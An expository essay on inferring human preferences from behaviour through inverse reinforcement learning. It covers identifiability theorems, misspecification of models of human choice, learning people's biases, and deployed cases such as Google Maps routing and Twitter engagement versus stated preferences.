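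In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved the last limit, which is that observing any number of experts isn't enough to determine what they want if the situation includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather. A farmer can't make it rain, so adding 100 to the farmer's reward for every rainy day wouldn't change any of the farmer's choices. A machine therefore can't tell from those choices how much the farmer likes rain for its own sake. It can still predict what the farmer will do. But the missing information is a problem for an AI that acts for everyone if it can do things people can't, because people's choices may contain little evidence about the outcomes that only the AI can bring about.

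Within these limits, a machine that observes people in many different circumstances can still rule out most of the wrong reward functions, provided it has a correct model of how people choose. All the positive results above assume it has one, in which people either always take the best option or follow the Boltzmann model with a known β.

### What if the machine doesn't know how people choose?

A woman sometimes buys a packet of peanut M&Ms. On some days she is hungry and wants them. On others she notices only afterwards that she has bought them, and says she hadn't wanted any. Most people would conclude that she likes M&Ms when she is hungry and otherwise buys them out of habit.

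Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what justifies a machine in inferring what a person wants from how they behave. In their terms, a "planner" p turns a person's reward function R (what they want) into a policy π (how they act), so p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The machine observes only π and has to work out both p and R, which is like having to name two numbers when told only that they add up to ten.

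Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: whatever R is, let p be the planner that ignores R and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann then single out three pairs that are easy to construct for anybody. For the woman in the shop, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Make sure the shop never runs out of M&Ms |
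| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep her away from M&Ms, even when she is hungry |
| Indifferent: buys M&Ms whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing helps, because she doesn't care what happens |

All three pairs predict the same purchases as the sensible explanation. If that explanation is correct, she should be sold the M&Ms when she is hungry and reminded when she isn't.

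Observing her in more shops doesn't help. If she walks past the M&Ms when the price doubles, the first reward function gives 1 for walking past at that price. Her remark that she hadn't wanted them doesn't help by itself either, because it is one more thing she does. The greedy planner makes the remark because it is rewarding, and the anti-greedy planner because it is awful. Amin and Singh's gambles fail for the same reason. If an agent chooses *x* over *y*, it values *x* at least as much as *y* if it is trying to do well, and at most as much if it is trying to do badly. If it would have chosen *x* regardless, the choice shows nothing about what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation would add nothing.

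The machine also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Any reward function and its exact negative both fit the behaviour it has observed. A course of action near the top of the possible range under one is near the bottom under the other, and one exactly in the middle loses half the range under both. So whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with everything it has observed.

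### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, even if the pairs in the table seem silly. Scientists face the same difficulty all the time, since endless strange theories fit any set of data, and they deal with it by choosing simple ones.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman would ever do is a million bits long. Applying a planner to a reward function gives her policy, so any pair that fits must contain that information and can't be much shorter than a million bits. The silly pairs are barely longer. The first reward function only has to give 1 for whatever this program does and 0 for anything else, and picking the action with the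 highest score takes a few lines of code. The pairs in the table are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

This is a theorem, provided the programming language can express such conversions briefly. Ordinary languages can, though Armstrong and Mindermann admit that somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0. The theorem doesn't show that the silly pairs are simpler than the sensible one. They offer informal arguments for that claim and call it a conjecture.

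One argument is that a sensible explanation of behaviour has to specify the size of every bias. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account must also explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who faced a standard puzzle about risky choices disagreed about which answer was rational. Choosing one of these views adds information that the behaviour does not contain.

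These arguments are suggestive, but they leave room for doubt. If many accounts of the woman's mistakes would be acceptable, the machine needs only the shortest of them. People may also really have something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. If so, the shortest program that predicts the woman might already contain a sensible planner and reward function, and this pair would be shorter than a silly one by the few lines of code it takes to construct the silly one.

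But the opposite of the sensible pair would still be a candidate. It puts a minus sign in front of the sensible R and replaces p with a planner that flips the sign of any reward function before using it. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. Under the usual way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs added four bits in all, the machine would consider it only 16 times likelier that the woman wants what she seems to want than that she wants the reverse. This is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

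Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it persists even if the definition also penalises slow programs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures that explain half of someone's life one way and half another.

As Skalse and Abate describe it, the result concerns a machine that learns the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of data, preferring whatever is simplest overall. It does not rule out a machine that starts with some knowledge of how people choose. Even the Boltzmann model excludes two of the pairs in the table, because it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But it would count the woman's accidental purchase of M&Ms as evidence that she wanted them.

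### How people read one another

People seem to do what the theorem rules out. They form fairly accurate ideas of what others want by watching them, and the people they watch often agree with those ideas.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must start from shared assumptions, which they call normative, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong's essay *Figuring out what Alice wants* illustrates this with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to flatter him by losing. Anyone who knew Alice could find out which by noticing how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she tells her closest friends. But this works only because they assume that people in love act in certain ways. They ignore the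 possibility that Alice loves Bob yet acts, in every situation, exactly like someone who only wants his money, because no human being is like that.

Armstrong is therefore fairly optimistic, and describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers can extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine, rather than work out the right ones from first principles. The same assumptions would work for everyone, whereas learning one person's values reveals nothing about the next person's.

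Commenters on the essay objected that this leaves the same problem, because the assumptions are inside people's heads, just as their preferences are. If behaviour can't reveal people's preferences, it can't reveal their assumptions either. One commenter asked what data a machine could learn the assumptions from, given that the theorem holds even if the machine knows everything a person would do.

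Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but proposed looking at how people's minds work as well as what they do. Suppose one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. They may call in the same situations, but most people would say that the first wants money and the second wants Bob. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can also observe how each version decides.

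This can solve the problem, but the machine must still assume, correctly, that a given quantity in Alice's head represents her chance of winning, and nobody can yet read such things off a human brain. Even a complete description of an agent may not be enough to tell what it wants. An earlier essay by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes an agent whose entire program is known. The agent presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch marked X, then presses a different button. The program is the same whether X is brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its wishes, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys.

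### Observation or premise?

A machine could learn a good deal about people's shared assumptions without asking anyone. Novels, court judgments and gossip are full of people explaining what others wanted and what mistakes they made. A machine that had read enough of them could predict that most people would call the unwanted M&Ms a mistake. Researchers could test that prediction because people state such judgements openly, whereas nobody has ever observed a reward function. To this extent the commenters' objection is too strong, because the machine can learn which judgements people make without working out what goes on in their heads.

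But a machine could predict that everyone would call the purchase a slip and still treat this only as a fact about what people say. To help the woman in the way most people would recommend, it also has to assume that people are roughly right about what others want. Observation can't supply that assumption, because the machine's predictions would be equally good without it, so designers have to build it in.

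A defender of observation might point out that all learning rests on premises. Physicists can't prove that nature will go on behaving as it has, and they too can face rival theories that fit every possible observation. But engineers will build the same bridge whichever of those theories they believe. The explanations of the M&Ms also fit every purchase the woman will ever make, yet someone trying to help her would give her more M&Ms if they believed one explanation and take them away if they believed another.

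So learning from people's judgements of one another is mostly observation, plus one premise that doesn't come from observation. The premise is modest and most people would accept it, and a machine could apply it to billions of people without consulting any of them. It is least reliable where people's judgements differ, as those of the Americans and Indians did, because someone then has to decide whose judgements the machine should use.

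People's ability to read each other is also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. They learned it in ordinary life, and they are much less sure what to think when a friend joins a strict religious order or comes back from hospital with a new personality. Relatives may argue for years about whether the friend has been coerced, set free or changed, the same three interpretations that applied to the switch marked X. An AI powerful enough to act for everyone could put many people in such situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild example in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

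## Can a machine learn people's mistakes along with their goals?

Since a machine can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone, designers have to give it some account of how people make mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that developing this account is most of the work of inferring people's goals.

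Christiano considers the easiest version of the problem, in which the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this version is wide open.

Suppose a mediocre chess player often loses her queen. A machine with a perfect model of her play would lose the queen just as often if it took her place. To play better on her behalf, it has to treat some of her moves as attempts to win and others as blunders, and a record of her moves doesn't show which are which. Engineers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but a perfectly accurate model, in Christiano's words, "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Any improvement on mimicry has to come from the model of her mistakes, which the machine uses to decide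 which parts of her behaviour to disregard.

In chess, designers can add the labels themselves, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains like this, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. Driving from one place to another is also such a domain, which helps explain the good results with Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, but designing a city or running a company is not. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the machine to pursue for them.

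This argument matters most for a machine that is supposed to do better than people, because one that only has to do what a person would do on a good day can use a much cruder model of human error. A commenter on Christiano's essay also suggested that, as a fallback, the machine could protect a person's ability to choose when a preference is unclear, even if that satisfies fewer of their preferences. That would limit the damage only if the machine can tell when a preference is unclear.

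### Alice puts off writing a paper

Steinhardt and Evans describe a machine that can't learn a person's mistakes along with her goals. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious and has a utility of -1 for her, and finishing brings her a reward R that the machine has to estimate. Each day of delay makes the reward slightly smaller, so a perfectly rational person would either write the paper on the first day or never write it. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes it on the ninth.

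Steinhardt and Evans gave this behaviour to two inference programs. The first assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of her relaxing, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she finally wrote it, the program's estimate of R ended up not much higher than its starting estimate. The second program allowed for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, and it never assigned a high probability to R being below 1.

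A machine that relied on the first program would have had no reason to be cautious on day six, and might have cancelled the paper for her.

Testing a system's predictions may not reveal this problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person loves boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A system that correctly infers the goal could do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that finer details, such as exactly how someone studies, would reveal the goal. They find this reasonable but not safe to rely on. Linguists similarly expected language models based on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat a sentence as a string of words, but for a long time the cruder models did better.

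Misspecification, a mismatch between how people choose and how the machine assumes they choose, can occur without any psychological bias. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a machine that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

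### How much error can the standard models tolerate?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when the machine has unlimited data. They used two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best course of action, and the stronger requires them to rank every possible course of action in the same order.

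A machine that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any misspecification, even by the weaker standard. It treats whatever a person does as the best thing they could have done, so if they always take the same wrong turn, it infers that they want to go that way.

The Boltzmann model is less sensitive to errors. By the stronger standard, it still works when the machine assumes a wrong value of the rationality parameter β. Suppose the true β of the commuter with the two routes is 1, but the machine assumes 5. It will infer a difference between the routes that is a fifth of the true size, but it will shrink all the other differences by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With only a few observations, though, assuming too high a β is still dangerous.

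By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The machine will still find the best course of action if the person takes every option sometimes and the best options most often. An online summary of the theorems, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone who usually takes the best option but sometimes picks at random. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a commuter who takes the best one on 70% of days and picks any of the three at random on the rest. The machine will see the routes used on 80%, 10% and 10% of days. It will correctly conclude that the first is the best but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good, so it may send the commuter down the worst route if the best one closes.

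Maximum causal entropy, a later relative of Ziebart and colleagues' method, tolerates a wrong value for the parameter that corresponds to β. By the stronger standard, this is the only error it tolerates.

None of the three models is reliable with a wrong discount rate or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate showed that this also holds for a much wider class of models, so a better model of human choice wouldn't automatically fix the problem.

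### The man who doesn't go swimming

A wrong discount rate can mislead a machine. For example, a man on his way home could stop at a swimming pool. The cold water would be worth −12 to him immediately, and feeling good an hour later would be worth 10. Going straight home is worth 0. If his discount factor γ is 0.9 per hour, the swim is worth −12 + 0.9 × 10 = −3 to him, so he usually goes home.

The machine assumes that γ is 0.95. From how often he goes home, it works out that the swim is worth −3, and then looks for two rewards that would produce this value. Here are two pairs that fit equally well:

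| Reward in the water | Reward an hour later | Value of the swim if γ = 0.95 | Value of the swim if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12.5 | 10 | −3 | −3.5 |
| 82.5 | −90 | −3 | +1.5 |

The pair in the top row is nearly right. With the other pair, anyone who applied the man's real discount factor would conclude that he should go swimming. Had the machine assumed 0.9 from the beginning, every pair that fitted his behaviour would have given the correct value of −3. (If the machine also makes its plans with 0.95, its mistakes cancel and it sends him home. But then it has only learned to copy him.)

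A wrong belief about what actions lead to can do the same. Suppose a shortcut floods on 20% of days but the machine estimates 10%. The machine could add 10 to the reward it infers a walker gets from finding the path dry and subtract 90 from the reward for finding it flooded. At the machine's estimated odds, this changes the shortcut's expected reward by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so the machine has no evidence against it. At the real odds, the change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, which makes the shortcut look 10 worse than it is.

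Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large these errors can get. Their scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the machine's discount rate or its account of what actions lead to is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

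Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had studied the same question using the numerical distance between the rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that this can mislead. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same choice. Many of the earlier results also assume strong log-concavity, which roughly means the fit gets steadily and sharply worse on every side of a single best answer. Hong and colleagues left open how often this assumption holds.

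Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, which can be very strange. If the machine assumed a γ of 0.901 instead of 0.9, it could still get the swimmer's feelings backwards, but only by inferring a pleasure of about 2,700 in the water followed by a misery of more than 3,000 an hour later. A machine that started by assigning such large swings a low probability would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could get around some of their results, provided designers don't accidentally rule out the true reward.

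But errors in the discount rate are unlikely to be as small as 0.001. Economists and psychologists have tried for decades to measure how people discount the future, and their estimates vary widely. Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should use IRL cautiously, check the rewards it produces, and perhaps combine it with other sources of data.

### Temptation

There is also good evidence that people don't have a constant discount rate. Many would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting captures this by dividing a reward that is *t* steps away by 1 + *kt*, where *k* measures impatience. The reward's value then drops steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows.

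*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a reward of 30 one step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they are a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

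*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an inference program that allows for this kind of inconsistency. In the main example, people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive", meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

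If Alice simply wanted doughnuts, her route would make no sense, because an identical shop was closer to where she started. The program calculates how likely many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise would be to produce her walk. The result is that either she is very erratic, or she is naive and moderately prefers the café. In the second case, her preference was strong enough for her to head for the café but not strong enough for her to walk past the doughnuts.

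The program's conclusion can also differ from a simple count of someone's choices. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two outings and went to the café on one. A standard program would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café visit as random noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is only slightly above even odds, but three meals are little evidence. The probability rose when the program initially assumed that random noise was less likely.

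When a program allows for more kinds of error, more explanations can fit the same behavior. If Beth took a route past a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program treats both explanations as possible.

Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's walks. The participants rated highest the explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. They had already seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café, which made those explanations easier to reach. The experiment supports the claim that the program's inferences about temptation are somewhat like people's. It can't show that the program or the participants are right about what somebody wants, because Alice and Beth were fictional and had no real preferences to check against.

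Skalse and Abate proved that even with a perfect model of hyperbolic discounting, IRL generally can't infer enough about a person's rewards to identify the optimal policy. It is also unclear what "optimal" means for the gym member, who wanted to exercise when signing up but later wanted to go home. The formula doesn't identify which choice was the mistake. Most of us would probably say it was going home, but someone who felt that the member had been pressured into joining might say it was signing up.

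### Learning biases from data

Programming in every bias by hand would take a long time, so researchers have also tried to get machines to learn them. In principle, a machine could watch people play games whose scoring it already knows, learn what mistakes they make, and use that to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. Because it would know the players' goals in advance, it wouldn't have to infer goals and biases from the same data.

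In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested methods that learn the model of choice and the reward function in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges. Skalse and Abate also describe more encouraging results from *Human irrationality*, whose experiments used many models from psychology. A wrong model of choice could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors got smaller as the model improved, so the worst case in the theorems isn't necessarily typical.

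*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road, which leaves out whatever doesn't seem worth attending to. In the paper's small driving world, reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. A car that drives onto ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars. A machine that assumed drivers notice everything could easily conclude that the second driver doesn't mind crashing.

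Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mix of three biases, and recorded 125 trips per driver. Their method recovered the tendency to overlook cones better than the tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful that drivers usually notice parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely shows in their driving. The researchers also applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic situations recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company.

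In these experiments, the machine knew what the simulated drivers wanted and had to infer only their biases, which is the reverse of IRL. Tests on real people are harder to design because researchers can't look up a person's true reward function and compare it with the machine's answer. They can pay volunteers to pursue a known goal, such as a high score, and check whether a machine can infer it. But people may make different mistakes when they pursue a score than when they choose a career or a spouse. To check the machine's answers about those choices, researchers would probably have to ask the people who made them.

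### People who are still finding out what they like

Some mistakes go away by themselves. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try westerns, musicals and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes because they don't yet know what they like.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, examines what a machine could learn from watching such a person. The machine sees what the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy it, and it updates its estimate of their tastes after every choice. What the machine can learn depends on how the viewer learns.

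The viewer might be a "no-regret" learner. The total shortfall between their enjoyment and what they would have had by watching their best genre every evening may then keep growing, but it grows more and more slowly, so the average shortfall per evening falls towards zero.

The machine can find out what this viewer likes best simply by assuming that it is whatever they watched last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total shortfall from following this rule is at most 1 more than the viewer's own, however many evenings go by. The rule works because the viewer does all the learning and the machine copies them one evening later.

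Imagine someone who watches thrillers every evening from the start. They might love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or they might like all films equally. They behave identically and have no regrets in either case, so the machine can't learn how much they like other films. Any estimate it makes will be far from the truth in at least one of the two cases, and observing more evenings won't correct it. If the service runs out of thrillers, the machine will have no basis for suggesting something else.

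The other kind of viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimate of how much they like each genre, and the estimate gets more accurate over time. This viewer never settles on thrillers completely but keeps watching other genres now and then. How often they watch each genre shows how much they like it.

Suppose a viewer watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries over 100 evenings. To estimate the rewards, the machine takes the logarithm of each share, subtracts the average of the three logarithms so that the rewards add up to zero, and divides by β. With β = 1, this gives about 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for documentaries. The early evenings distort the shares, but their effect shrinks as the viewer keeps watching.

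Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the machine's average error shrinks towards zero in this case. If the viewer's accumulated error about their own tastes grows no faster than the square root of the number of evenings, the machine's accumulated error grows only slightly faster than that. The guarantee applies once the viewer has tried everything at least once, and it is weaker if they rarely choose some genre. For example, it is roughly ten times weaker if documentaries take up 1% of evenings instead of 10%. So the machine learns least about what people avoid, which may include the things they most want it to protect them from.

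The full results cover three aims: finding the best option, predicting how often a Boltzmann chooser with the same tastes would take each option, and estimating the whole reward function. With a no-regret learner, the machine can only find the best option. With a Boltzmann learner, it can estimate the whole reward function, but the guarantees for the other two aims are still conjectures. All of this holds whether the person faces the same choice repeatedly or makes choices that affect the situation they face next.

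The machine can provably estimate all of a viewer's tastes, but the guarantee that it will find their favourite is only conjectured. In the simple film example, the proved result already provides some protection, because if the estimate for every genre is off by at most 0.1, the machine's choice can't be more than 0.2 worse than the best. The conjectured guarantees are stronger because they wouldn't weaken when the viewer rarely chooses some option.

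These results are useful for mistakes caused by ignorance, but they don't help with mistakes caused by temptation, which can persist despite experience. Someone can smoke for twenty years, regret every cigarette and still smoke. In contrast, a no-regret learner's mistakes become negligible with experience, and a Boltzmann learner ends up with a perfect estimate of what everything is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited powers of reasoning don't work this way, and leave more realistic learners for future research.

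The machine in these proofs also only observes people, without influencing them. A real film service chooses which films to show, so it affects which tastes the viewer gets a chance to discover. It can also mistake an impulsive click for something the viewer wanted.

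## What have deployed systems learned from watching users?

Map apps, social networks and chatbots already learn from what their users do, using far more data than any of the experiments described so far. Companies have therefore tested how well this works on millions of people.

### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used IRL to learn which routes travellers prefer anywhere in the world. Their map had 200 million states, each a stretch of road. They took two weeks of trips made with navigation switched on, discarded those with loops or poor GPS signals, and trained the system on 110 million routes.

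Their algorithm adapts maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The version that worked best allows for every route a driver might take over the next ten stretches of road, then assumes the driver follows the best route after that. It trained much faster than the original method, and its predictions were slightly better, perhaps because people plan in a similar way.

A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The fastest route matched on 38.9% of trips. Penalties that engineers had set by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, raised the figure to 42.8%, and IRL raised it to 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report this last increase as a 15.9% relative gain over the hand-set penalties. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1%.

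Most of the gain seems to have come from local knowledge rather than a better understanding of drivers' general tastes. In the nine test areas, a simple model that learned how drivers weigh features such as road surface and speed limit predicted 45.5% of car trips, against 42.7% for the hand-tuned version. A model with a separate adjustable number for every stretch of road predicted 49.3%. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that always stands open. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system gave that stretch a large reward. The drivers presumably didn't care about the gate. The reward makes up for the map's mistake, so it produces good directions even though it is a poor account of what drivers want.

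Learning drivers' route preferences is an easy case. Drivers enter their destination directly, so the system only has to infer how they feel about traffic, hills and rough roads. They often repeat similar trips, usually find out within the hour whether a route was slow, and are rarely tempted by a route they will later regret.

Even so, the test measures agreement with what drivers did, not whether they were happy with their routes. The drivers had navigation switched on, so many were presumably following Google's suggestions, and the system partly learned from its own earlier advice. Barnes and colleagues also expect it to have learned some rewards that don't reflect people's real preferences, because the recorded routes are imperfect.

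### When people stay longer and enjoy it less

People who open a social media feed don't type in what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. That makes sense if people engage with what they want to see.

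*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may wish someone would take them away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would more likely have been what the guest wanted.

In their model, every user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. Suppose each item in a feed is worth 2 to the reflective self while it is still interested, and whatever else the user could do in that time is worth 1. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self doesn't weigh anything up. With probability *p*, an item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next one whatever the reflective self thinks. On average,

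items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (2 − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user views after that, each of which wastes time worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
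| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A company that saw sessions grow from five items to eight couldn't tell from this whether it had made its users better or worse off. If it kept making the feed more tempting, sessions would grow to ten items, and the feed would no longer do the user any good. If the feed became any more tempting than that, the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, would stop opening it, and the average would drop to zero. This fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

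The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, but it wrongly assumes that people's choices show what they want. It could do better by tracking whether people come back, since the reflective self makes that decision. But the user with the "more tempting" feed keeps coming back even though the benefit has fallen by 60%.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The two-selves model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not whether they do on a real platform. Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random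 order and reported, for each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the difference in ratings between the tweets the algorithm chose and the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation of the newest tweets' ratings, a measure of how much those ratings varied.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
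| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

Most of these effects are small. But Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. With all that engagement data, the algorithm picked political tweets that people wanted less than the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

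Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so the feed was also more one-sided.

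When a person had rated several tweets equally, the researchers favored the less hostile ones. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. But the researchers chose that rule, and neither the users' clicks nor their answers would have produced it.

The simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform could search for polite tweets from the other side, which people might welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

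### Advertisements and opinions

Behaviour can still be good evidence of what people think, at least for large groups. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1.5 million advertisements from 122,636 advertisers in Meta's public library with opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. The library records the states, age groups and genders that each advertisement reached, and the study corrected these figures for the size of each group in the US census. Regions that had seen similar advertisements tended to give similar survey answers. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of age-and-gender groups, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

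They then trained language models on 50 million exercises built from the advertisements, such as predicting which group an advertisement had reached most, or rewriting it for a different group. The researchers scored the models out of 100 for how closely their answers to more than 14,000 Pew questions matched the public's. Training raised the score of a medium-sized model from 81.2 to 85.8 and that of a large one from 85.1 to 86.7. On surveys conducted after the models' original training data ended, the medium-sized model gained 1.8 points and the large one 0.2.

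So the models learned something about public opinion, though the large one learned little that helped with new surveys. It is unclear how much they learned from people's actions, because viewers don't choose their advertisements. If a retirement home asks Meta to show its advertisement to people over 65, the library will record that older people saw it, whether or not they were interested. Correcting for group size doesn't remove this effect. The data therefore mix people's behaviour with advertisers' beliefs about them. Those beliefs may well help to predict opinions, so accurate predictions are weaker evidence that people's actions reveal their opinions.

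### What chatbot users do next

Chatbot users leave a richer record because they react in words. A user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe is telling the chatbot directly what they want. If a company later uses that request to train a model for everyone else, it serves as indirect evidence.

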